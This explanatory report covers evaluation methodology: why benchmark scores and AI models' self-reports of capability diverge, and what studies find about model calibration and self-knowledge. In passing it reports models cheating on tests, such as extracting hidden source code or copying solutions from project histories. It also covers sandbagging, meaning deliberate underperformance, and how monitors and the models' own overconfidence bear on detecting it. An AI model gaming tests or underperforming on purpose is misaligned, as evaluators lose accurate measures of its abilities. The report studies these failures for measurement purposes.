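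| The direct measure is biased | The gap changes with the scoring rule, the software or the choice of test items | Change these one at a time, and check passes as well as failures |
| The measures covered different tasks or people | The gap shrinks among cases that both covered | Compare only those cases, or weight both results to the same mix |

If the two measures have different targets, they may both be correct. Suppose a model's answer to "can you solve this?" reflects whether it would succeed in at least one of several tries, while the test scores a single attempt. We can rescore the test on the same basis, counting a task as solved if any of six attempts succeeded, and check whether the measures then agree.

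A quick check for random error is to compare the gap between the two measures with its standard error. If the measures have standard errors of 5 and 4 percentage points and their errors are independent, the gap has a standard error of √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4 points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. A retest is more convincing, provided it includes more than the tasks with the largest gaps. Those gaps are partly due to luck, so they would tend to shrink even if one measure were badly biased.

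Differences in coverage are easy to miss because both numbers can be right. If a model completes 90% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, it will complete 80% of a set with 80 short tasks and 20 long ones, but only 55% of a set with 30 short tasks and 70 long ones. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes a related problem called spectrum bias. A study that includes only very healthy and very sick people leaves out the cases that are hardest to diagnose, which makes a test look more accurate than it is. People's choices can also change the coverage, as when developers in METR's experiment held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

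Models often overstate their abilities, so a biased self-report is a reasonable first guess at the cause. But the direct measure needs as much scrutiny, because changing its scoring or software can move the result by more than the gap we want to explain.

### The scoring rule

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated 50% time horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these attempts.

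| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and they measure slightly different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules. But a cheating attempt is weak evidence about whether the model could have solved the task honestly, because it might have cheated on a task it was able to solve. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The obvious follow-up is to close the loopholes and rerun the same tasks.

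Until someone does that, it makes sense to report the extremes. The FDA similarly suggests calculating a medical test's performance twice when some results are ambiguous, once counting those results as positive and once as negative. If a conclusion holds both ways, it doesn't depend on the scoring rule.

### The software around the model

A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

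Those two scores came from different reasoning-effort settings, but the gap remains when the settings match. At maximum effort the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, and the gap was wider at every other setting. At "none", for example, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7%.

ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measuring different things. The standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. The 62.7% is therefore a fair result for the first purpose, but it would seriously underestimate what Astra can do with OpenAI's own tools. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is worse than using either harness for both models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9%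 and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The 7.8% came from the standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7%.

OpenAI had already investigated Sol's low score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that 7.8% seemed odd for a model that had beaten video games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers examined some of Sol's attempts and noticed that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When they changed both settings and reran the public games, the score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

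This diagnosis is convincing because the researchers found a specific mechanism and the score rose when they removed it. However, OpenAI investigated because the score was surprisingly low. A developer has much less reason to search for settings that make its model's score too high.

### Faulty and leaked test items

SWE-bench Pro is a coding benchmark built from past changes to real software projects. A model passes a task if its code passes a set of hidden tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public tasks). Five software engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and found 249 broken (34.1%).

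Some faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions for lacking details that the instructions never mention. Others raise scores because they barely check the requested feature and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers picked this second fault as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents picked it for 4.1%.

A model can score above 70% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks, because it may pass some of the broken ones. The best model passes 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% are broken, at least 10% of all tasks are broken ones that it passed. Lenient tests may explain some of these passes, and the model may have guessed or remembered a missing detail in others. The 30% could also be too low, because OpenAI gave the deeper review only to the flagged tasks, and the filter may have missed faults in the other 445.

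Leaked test items raise the score, because a model that saw the tasks or their solutions in training can pass without the ability the test is supposed to measure. One sign of a leak is success on tasks that nobody should be able to solve from the information given. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, all from an older coding benchmark. One required a parameter named "edit_only", which the instructions didn't explicitly call for. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that parameter.

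To look for more leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. The test found leaks but didn't measure how much they raise the score. Researchers could estimate that by writing new tasks of similar difficulty and seeing how far the score falls.

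Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do by giving it suitable prompts, tools and computing resources. Weak elicitation lowers the score, so testers can detect it by improving the setup and checking whether the score rises. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed the model 32 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. Performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so a higher token limit would probably not have helped much.

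The developer's own software isn't always the best choice. METR estimated the model's time horizon at less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex harness, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's harness. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for slightly different workflows, though the two estimates also used somewhat different tasks.

A model might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. This lowers the score too, and it's harder to detect because the model could fail the same way on every retest. Possible signs include failing easy tasks while passing harder ones, scoring far lower than on similar benchmarks, and a plan to fail in the model's reasoning. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of sandbagging. The automated monitor it used had caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier work, but METR acknowledges that it might not find direct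 evidence even if a model were sandbagging.

### Stating the assumptions behind a test

No evaluator can rule out all of these faults. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR deals with this by listing what it took on trust from OpenAI, including these assurances:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities.
- It had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
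- It had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.
- It knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

METR writes that it assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. Readers can see from the list what could overturn the result. For example, if OpenAI had withheld a much better harness, the measured time horizon would be too low. METR also discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report.

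For faults that it could investigate, METR recalculated the time horizon under other choices.

| Version of the analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Without seven tasks that METR found problematic | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counted as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

METR concluded that none of these changes would affect its judgement that the model posed a low risk. Removing the seven tasks also raised the time horizon of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, by about the same 28%. The faulty tasks therefore lowered both models' time horizons but hardly affected the comparison between the two models.

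METR found the seven tasks by reviewing only failed runs, which it calls "a highly biased procedure". Such a review can reveal correct work that the test rejected but not bad work that the test accepted, so its corrections can only raise the score.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same limitation. It covered 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The audit does not show how many of the other 362 tasks have tests that accept wrong solutions.

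### Why rechecking only the disagreements misleads

A similar bias arises when researchers ask an expert to settle only the cases where two measures disagree. In the earlier example, the self-report is 90% accurate and the test is 80% accurate, with independent errors. Suppose the expert is never wrong.

| Case | Share of tasks | Does the expert check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | No |
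| Only the self-report right | 18% | Yes |
| Only the test right | 8% | Yes |
| Both wrong | 2% | No |

The expert settles every disagreement correctly but misses the 2% of cases where both measures are wrong, because the measures agree in those cases. If we assume the agreements are correct, the self-report appears to be 92% accurate (72 + 18 + 2) and the test 82% (72 + 8 + 2).

Two percentage points may not matter much, but this procedure overstates accuracy more when the two measures share more errors. If the test is also wrong wherever the self-report is wrong, both are wrong on 10% of tasks. The self-report is then right in every disagreement, so it appears to be 100% accurate and the test appears to be 90% accurate.

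In medicine the procedure is called discrepant analysis. It is tempting when a new test may detect infections that the reference test misses, a situation Green, Black and Johnson (1998) describe in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*. Hadgu (2000) rejects the practice outright in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method*.

The FDA also advises against checking only the disagreements, and says that sensitivity and specificity can't be validly estimated without checking at least some of the agreements. It says a perfect referee for the disagreements can show which measure is right more often, but not by how much. In our example, though, the 10-point difference in overall accuracy is still correct, because the hidden errors, where both measures are wrong, raise the apparent accuracy of each by the same 2 points. Sensitivity and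 specificity are harder to recover, because those errors also change how many tasks we count as ones the model can do. Repeating one of the original measures can't replace a referee, because a biased measure will probably make the same mistake again.

In *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) use an invented example to show how to investigate disagreements between tests properly. A new test and an imperfect reference test both classify the same 3,000 specimens. A perfect test then checks 200 random specimens from each of the four possible combinations of results.

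| Result | Share of all specimens | Diseased among the 200 checked |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 60% | 95% |
| New test positive only | 20% | 40% |
| Reference positive only | 6.7% | 15% |
| Both negative | 13.3% | 15% |

Multiplying the two percentages in each row gives the share of all specimens that are diseased and have that result. The first two rows add up to 65%, and all four add up to 68%. The new test therefore detects 65/68 of the diseased specimens, a sensitivity of 95.6%. Scoring it against the reference alone would give 90%. Rechecking only the disagreements would give 98.6%, because that method counts every result the two tests agree on as correct.

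In this example, rechecking the disagreements gets closer to the truth than leaving the reference uncorrected. But Hawkins and colleagues show that either estimate can be more biased, and we can't tell which is without checking some agreements. Their design uses 800 checks, whereas checking specimens at random would take about 1,450 to estimate sensitivity as precisely.

*Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reviews 209 articles on imperfect or missing gold standards and calls for more research into whether the modified designs, which check some agreements, remove enough of the bias. The third test is often imperfect too. An expert who reviews AI output can make mistakes, especially after seeing the verdicts they are supposed to check. In the SWE-bench Pro review, OpenAI had its engineers form their own view of each task before reading the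 automated analysis.

Adding assumptions makes it possible to use very few checks. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* reports a method that required judgements on only 307 of 4,302 cases. The method estimated a model's specificity at 87.5%, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation, but its interval was wider because many inputs to the statistical analysis were uncertain.

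When errors are rare, the sample of agreements has to be fairly large. In our example with independent errors, the measures agree on 74% of tasks and are both wrong on 2%, so about 1 in 37 agreements is wrong. A random sample of 200 agreements would contain five or six errors on average, while a sample of 20 would probably contain none.

### A worked diagnosis

Suppose we show a model a few example coding tasks and ask what share of such tasks it would complete. Its answer is 80%. We then run it once on 400 tasks, and it passes 220, or 55%. If a single cause explained the whole gap, we would expect roughly the following success rates from a retest, a run with a new harness, and an expert's manual check of the original attempts.

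| Sole cause of the gap | Retest | New harness | Hand check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck in the test | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| The grader rejects correct solutions | 55% | 55% | 80% |
| Weak elicitation by the old harness | 55% | 80% | 55% |
| Deliberate underperformance | 55% | Probably 55% | 55% |
| The model overestimates itself | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| The claim has a different target | 55% | 55% | 55% |
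| The claim covers different tasks | 55% | 55% | 55% |

We can rule out bad luck before the retest. If the true success rate were 80%, the score on 400 tasks would have a standard error of 2 points, but the actual score was 25 points lower. Leaked tasks can't explain the gap either, because they would raise the score, so the true success rate would be even further below the model's self-reported 80%.

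The last four rows have the same predictions, so these three checks can't show that the model overestimates itself. We also need to ask it about each of the 400 tasks separately, stating exactly what counts as success. If its claims then average 55%, the original question caused the disagreement.

Real gaps often have several causes. Suppose the retest gives 54% and the new harness gives 57%, both close enough to 55% to be chance. Experts then check 50 random passes and 50 random failures from the original run. They reject 5 of the passes (10%) and accept 15 of the failures (30%). The corrected success rate is

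0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.63

or 63%, give or take about 7 points. If the experts had checked only the failures, we would have added the 13.5 points of wrongly rejected work without subtracting the 5.5 points of wrongly accepted work, and the result would have been 68.5%.

Finally, we ask the model about each task separately, and its claims imply a success rate of 74%. Of the original gap of 25 points, about 6 came from the vague question and 8 from the grader. The other 11 points (between 4 and 18, given the small hand check) probably come from the model overestimating its ability, but they could also come from deliberate underperformance or a weakness that both harnesses share. The next step is therefore to read the transcripts of tasks that the model was confident about but failed.

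## What models say about their own capability

In the worked example, the last 11 points of the gap probably came from the model overestimating its ability. Several studies have looked for this kind of error across many models. They ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, run the attempt separately, and compare the estimates with the results.

### Asking before the attempt

A model that estimates its chance of success after writing an answer can inspect that answer, so the estimate partly measures how well the model checks finished work. To get a forecast, researchers have to stop the model from solving the task first. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) told each model not to solve the problem, warned that a wrong prediction could be very costly, and asked for a single percentage. The percentage was the model's chance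 of success in one attempt, which is also what the test measured.

For short tasks, Barkan and colleagues also switched off hidden reasoning in models that have it, because a model could otherwise have solved the whole problem in its reasoning before giving its estimate. But this means the estimates describe those models in a weaker mode than many people use.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated and actual success rates. A well-calibrated model succeeds on about 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance. Discrimination is the ability to rank tasks that will succeed above tasks that will fail. (It is unrelated to discriminant validity.)

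A model can have one without the other. Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks and complete 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate for each task it completes | 50% | 95% |
| Estimate for each task it fails | 50% | 85% |
| Average estimate | 50% | 90% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.45 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.36 |

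Model A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the tasks apart. Model B ranks every success above every failure but is far too confident.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If p⁺ is the estimate for a randomly chosen success and p⁻ is the estimate for a randomly chosen failure, then

AUROC = P(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ × P(p⁺ = p⁻)

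Guessing gives 0.5. To find the calibration error, researchers sort the estimates into bands, usually ten, and measure the gap between the mean estimate and the success rate in each band. They then average these gaps, weighting each by the number of tasks in its band. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses all three measures to test whether AI agents recognise tasks that they can't complete because something is blocking them.

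The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and here it favours Model A, but Model B is more useful in practice. After a few results, anyone could learn that an 85% from Model B means failure, whereas no correction could produce a ranking from Model A's answers.

Luck limits the AUROC just as it limits a correlation. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each task in one half of a test and a 20% chance of solving each task in the other half, and it states those chances exactly. With one attempt per task, its expected AUROC is only 0.80, because it will fail some of the easier tasks and solve some of the harder ones.

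### Overconfidence on coding tasks

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 short Python tasks. The newest models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5).

More capable models were not generally better at judging their own capability. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, and discrimination seemed to improve. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, yet several of them discriminated better than most Claude models.

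Agents can be very overconfident on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but succeeded only 22% of the time. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three methods it compared. It concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs recalibrating before anyone reads it as a probability.

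Recalibrating a model's stated confidence still requires results from direct tests. It can also stop working when the tasks change. If a model's stated chance of success is 90% on nearly every task, the correct adjustment for easy tasks will be much too small for hard ones.

Overconfidence makes it harder for a model to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, precisely enough to hit a chosen score. Suppose a model believes it can solve 90% of a test, wants to score 45%, and so fails half the tasks on purpose. If it can really solve only 60%, it will score about 30%. Barkan and colleagues argue that current models would miss a target score by enough for evaluators to notice. However, a model that only wanted a low score wouldn't need accurate estimates of its ability.

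### What models learn from failure

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether experience makes models less overconfident. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write Python functions. The model earned $1 for a correct function and lost $1 for an incorrect one. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the function and learned the outcome, and all of this remained in the conversation.

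The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with slight adjustments for two models released later. Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and each model went through all of them. Half of the contracts were therefore solvable, and a model that accepted every contract would make no profit on average. A perfect forecaster would make an average of $0.50 per contract.

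All the models kept predicting success rates above 50%, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the contracts offered. Profits also rose considerably for the other Claude Sonnet models and for GPT-4.5.

These models' AUROCs hardly improved, so they made more money mainly by accepting fewer contracts. A model with modest discrimination can profit from being more selective. If it accepts only half the contracts and 70% of those succeed, it earns 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3), or $0.20 per contract offered.

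The decisions also provide some evidence about the estimates. If a model stated one probability and acted on another, its self-report would be a poor measure of its expectations. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' stated probabilities were too high but still predicted their decisions. Each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its stated probability was above a threshold and declined them when it was below.

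This experiment can't show whether a model's predictions reflect information about its own abilities in particular. For each task, either all the models could do it or none could, so a model could have made perfect predictions using only information about which tasks are hard for AI in general.

### Confidence during longer tasks

The third experiment used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which a model edits real software to fix a reported problem. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. It estimated its chance of solving the task after every call and again after submitting its work. Barkan and colleagues tested ten models, including four with reasoning switched on.

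All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average as they became familiar with a task, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Discrimination was significantly better after submission than after the first call for only four of the ten models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 without reasoning. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

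The Sonnet models' AUROCs rose early in the tasks and then fell below their starting values. The models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to solve, so their confidence better separated those tasks from the ones they went on to fail. Their confidence also rose on the failed tasks, but more slowly, which eventually undid the improvement. Several of these models separated the two groups better again when asked to reflect on their submitted work.

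Kaddour and colleagues similarly found that estimates made before an attempt tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the differences were not always significant. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. That would fit the results for the Sonnet models, but it hasn't been tested against other explanations, such as the effect of a long conversation.

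Some of the measured overconfidence may be due to the serious faults that OpenAI found in about 16% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. If the tests rejected correct work on all of those tasks, a model's real success rate could be as much as 16 percentage points higher than its score. But faulty tests can't explain why the Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, because every estimate a model made during a task was judged against the same final result.

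### Is the answer about the model itself?

A model's estimate of its own capability can be accurate without drawing on any information specific to that model. If most models score lower on organic chemistry than on geography, a model could predict its own scores from general knowledge about AI, or just from how difficult the questions look. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) describes a study designed to separate this general knowledge from self-knowledge.

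They used nine evaluations. One measured capability, as accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The others measured behaviour:

- demographic bias in decisions such as loans
- abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees
- choosing a wrong answer that earns more points
- using forbidden tools under pressure
- breaking an airline's rules for a customer
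- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- harmful actions such as blackmail in a simulated company

Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or mid-sized models once each, and Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both with and without reasoning, for a total of 12 entries. For each entry, they measured how the rate of a behaviour varied across situations, such as accuracy across exam subjects. They then compared 15 ways of predicting these rates and scored each by its correlation with the measured rates. A method that gave the same answer for every situation scored zero. For example, Llama-3.3-70B answered that it would give in to a disagreeing user 0% of the time in every subject, so its answers could not be used to predict where it gives in most.

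Blandfort and Pawar took two precautions that make their results easier to trust. They estimated a noise ceiling for each set of measured rates and dropped the sets in which random error outweighed reliable variation. They also used one part of the data to choose the prompts and settings, wrote down their main predictions, and then scored a held-out part once. Of 13 predictions, nine held, one held partly and three failed.

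Some methods gave only a description of the situation, some added the model's measured record in other situations, and some showed the exact test questions. The study then compared the model's answers about itself with several controls.

- **The same question about "capable AI agents in general".** If the answer predicts the model's behaviour equally well, the question about itself probably drew on general knowledge.
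- **Other models' answers about themselves.** Blandfort and Pawar averaged these and used them to predict the model under test. Answers that contain self-knowledge should fit the model that gave them best.
- **An outside analyst.** Claude Sonnet 4 read the same record as the model under test and made its own predictions. A model with private knowledge of itself should make better use of its own record.
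- **The average measured behaviour of other models.** This method never asks the model anything. It shows how much of the variation all the models share.

The correlations on the held-out data were as follows.

| Prediction | Average over evaluations | Capability only |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report from a description | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Self-report with the model's own record | 0.19 | 0.10 |
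| Outside analyst with the same record | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| Self-report with the exact questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact questions | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

More information helped, but asking about the model itself did not. With the exact questions, the difference between the self-report and the general question was −0.03 (95% interval −0.10 to 0.03).

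The analyst's advantage is harder to interpret, because Claude Sonnet 4 may be better at reading records than the smaller models are. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had the six smaller models read one another's records. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 when a model predicted itself from its own record, and 0.25 when it predicted another model from that model's record.

Other models' answers also have an unfair advantage in the table because they are averaged across several models, which removes some of their random error. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. On average, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of other models. If the answers contained much self-knowledge, the gap should have been larger.

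The frontier models did not do clearly better than the smaller ones. On the four evaluations used for this comparison, their self-reports from a description had correlations 0.02 higher, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. When frontier models did predict better, they were also better at predicting AI agents in general.

### Why capability is a special case

A model that saw the exact questions predicted its results with a correlation of 0.43. This alone doesn't show moderate self-knowledge, because the question about AI agents in general gave 0.40, and other models' average accuracy gave 0.83 without any self-report.

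It would be a mistake to conclude that models know nothing about their own capability. The models mostly agreed on which subjects were hard, so there was very little self-knowledge for the study to find. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation was specific to a model with

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's results and the average of the other models, and c is the noise ceiling. For capability the share was about 0.04, or 4%. This means that r was already about 98% of the ceiling, since 0.98² is 0.96. A model with perfect self-knowledge could have raised the correlation by only another 2% of the ceiling, which would be very hard to detect with 23 subjects in the held-out data.

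The capability result is therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge. A high correlation would also have been weak evidence for it, because a model could get one just by knowing which subjects are hard. The models were not very good even at judging which subjects are hard. Other models' scores would have been a better guide to a new model's weakest subjects than the new model's own answers.

These correlations also don't measure a model's overall level of ability, which capability claims are often about. The models in this study underestimated their accuracy by an average of 8 percentage points when given only a description, and overestimated it by 7 when given the exact questions. So overconfidence on coding tasks doesn't guarantee overconfidence on every kind of capability question.

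The 4% applies only to exam subjects and this group of models. Models may differ more in which long software tasks they can complete, because their developers train them with different tools and data. If so, self-knowledge could contribute more there, and a similar null result would be more informative.

The evaluation of demographic bias offered a better chance of finding self-knowledge, since about 76% of the reliable variation in the held-out data was model-specific. With the exact questions, the self-report and the general question both had a correlation of 0.26. After removing what the average of other models could predict, self-reports still had a correlation of 0.15, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.26. This may reflect a little self-knowledge, but the models could also have noticed features of the questions that the average doesn't capture.

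### The self-flattering shift

Models gave more favorable rates for themselves than for AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate was bad, they gave themselves lower rates, by an average of 15 percentage points when they had only a description and 9 points when they saw the exact questions. On capability, where a high rate is good, they gave themselves rates 7 and 2 points higher, respectively. A general tendency to give low numbers wouldn't explain this pattern. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after they had seen the held-out results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

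A flattering answer can be the more accurate one. On choosing wrong answers that earn more points, the description-only self-reports were 2 points too low on average, while answers about AI agents in general were 31 points too high. On capability, the self-reports were 8 points too low and the general answers were 15 points too low. Asking about AI agents in general removes the flattering shift but can introduce a different error.

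If models have information about their own bad behaviour but withhold it when asked directly, a less direct question might elicit it. Survey researchers use list experiments for this. They show some people a list of harmless behaviours and others the same list plus one sensitive behaviour, and ask only how many apply to them. If the average count is 1.8 for the short list and 2.1 for the long one, about 30% of people do the sensitive thing, though no individual has admitted it.

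Blandfort and Pawar ran list experiments on the six smaller models for four of the behavioural evaluations, asking about each situation 100 times. The average correlation with measured behaviour was 0.00, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.10. The technique therefore revealed no hidden knowledge, but it may not have been able to. List experiments work on people because they understand that giving only a count protects them, whereas a model trained to deny a behaviour may also leave it out of the count. Capability was not among the four evaluations, so we can't conclude from this experiment whether models hide what they know about their abilities.

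Other wordings worked only in isolated cases. Asking in slang and adding that models do this all the time raised one model's correlation to about 0.47 on the forbidden-tools evaluation, but other models responded to the same wording with flat denials or noise.

### Measured behaviour as ground truth

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, set a less demanding standard for self-knowledge. They count a self-report as successful if it matches what the model does, wherever the model got the information. In their benchmark, they ask a model, for example, whether an edit to a prompt would change its answer, or how often its code would use a certain feature. They sample the model's answers several times and treat the results as ground truth.

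One of the nine tasks, self-accuracy, asks for the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. The score for each question is

1 − (stated probability − measured success rate)²

In one case Claude Opus 4.7 gave itself a 60% chance of answering correctly, but all five of its sampled answers were wrong. The score is one minus the squared error, so it still got 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. Six frontier models averaged 0.79 on this task, not much above the minimum of 0.75 that a predictor would score by giving the model's average success rate for every question. That minimum holds because squared error around the mean can't average more than 0.25 for numbers between 0 and 1.

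Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the dummy predictor's score and call the difference skill. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average skill of 0.147 across the nine tasks. Skill can't reach 1 on most of the tasks. On self-accuracy, the dummy predictor scores 0.75 or more, so skill can't exceed 0.25. The same reasoning limits skill to 0.5 on yes/no tasks and to a little over 0.5 on average. The models still have a lot of room to improve, but less than Zeng and colleagues suggest when they describe 0.147 as far from the ceiling of 1.

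Measured behaviour is a reasonable ground truth for a question about what a model will do, apart from sampling error. With five samples and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate will typically be off by about 22 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar's noise ceilings account for this error, but the skill score doesn't. For a question about what a model can do, measured behaviour can also mislead because the test may use a weak prompt or reject correct work.

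The self-accuracy prompt usually includes the correct answer. The model then predicts whether it would give that answer, which is easier than judging whether it could find the answer unaided. Hiding the correct answer lowered the six models' average score from 0.79 to 0.76.

### Training a model to predict itself

Some earlier researchers claimed that models have special access to facts about themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to single prompts. They interpreted the results as evidence of introspection because a model could predict itself better than another model could predict it.

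Blandfort and Pawar repeated this kind of training with four models and also found large gains. Llama-3.3-70B had to predict things like the second word of its next answer, and its accuracy on new categories of prompt rose from 46% to 74%. But its average correlation on the self-reports described above rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Learning to predict its next answer apparently didn't teach the model how it tends to behave across many situations.

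They then trained models on those tendencies directly. The models learned to predict how often they would say yes to different kinds of question, including kinds left out of training. For Llama, the correlation between predicted and actual rates rose from 0.46 to above 0.7.

The training also changed the tendency the models were learning to predict, by about 27 percentage points for Llama and 5 for Gemma-4-31B. Suppose a model says yes to 80% of some kind of question, and we train it to report 80%. If the same training lowers the rate to 60%, the report is no longer accurate. So researchers have to measure the behaviour again after training.

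Even a new measurement can be misleading. After training, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour on the demographic bias evaluation rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, even though that prediction doesn't use Llama's self-reports. Llama had become more typical and easier to predict, so only about 0.09 of the gain could be self-knowledge. The training didn't help with capability, where Gemma's correlation fell from 0.23 to 0.20.

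Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions, and improved the average skill of three models from different families at predicting their own behaviour. They scored the trained models against newly measured behaviour, so outdated targets can't explain the improvement. Some of the improvement carried over to kinds of questions the models had not been trained on.

Zeng and colleagues also repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison between models. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted how Llama-3.1-8B would respond to edited prompts better than Llama could. But when they paired Qwen with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. They conclude that success depended at least as much on how capable the predictor was as on whether it was predicting itself.

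## What people say about AI's effect on their work

People who work with AI also make claims about its capability, usually by estimating how much faster or more productive it makes them (their uplift). These claims get the most attention when they come from staff at AI companies. If AI makes AI researchers much faster, the time between new models could shrink, and staff reports may be an early sign of this.

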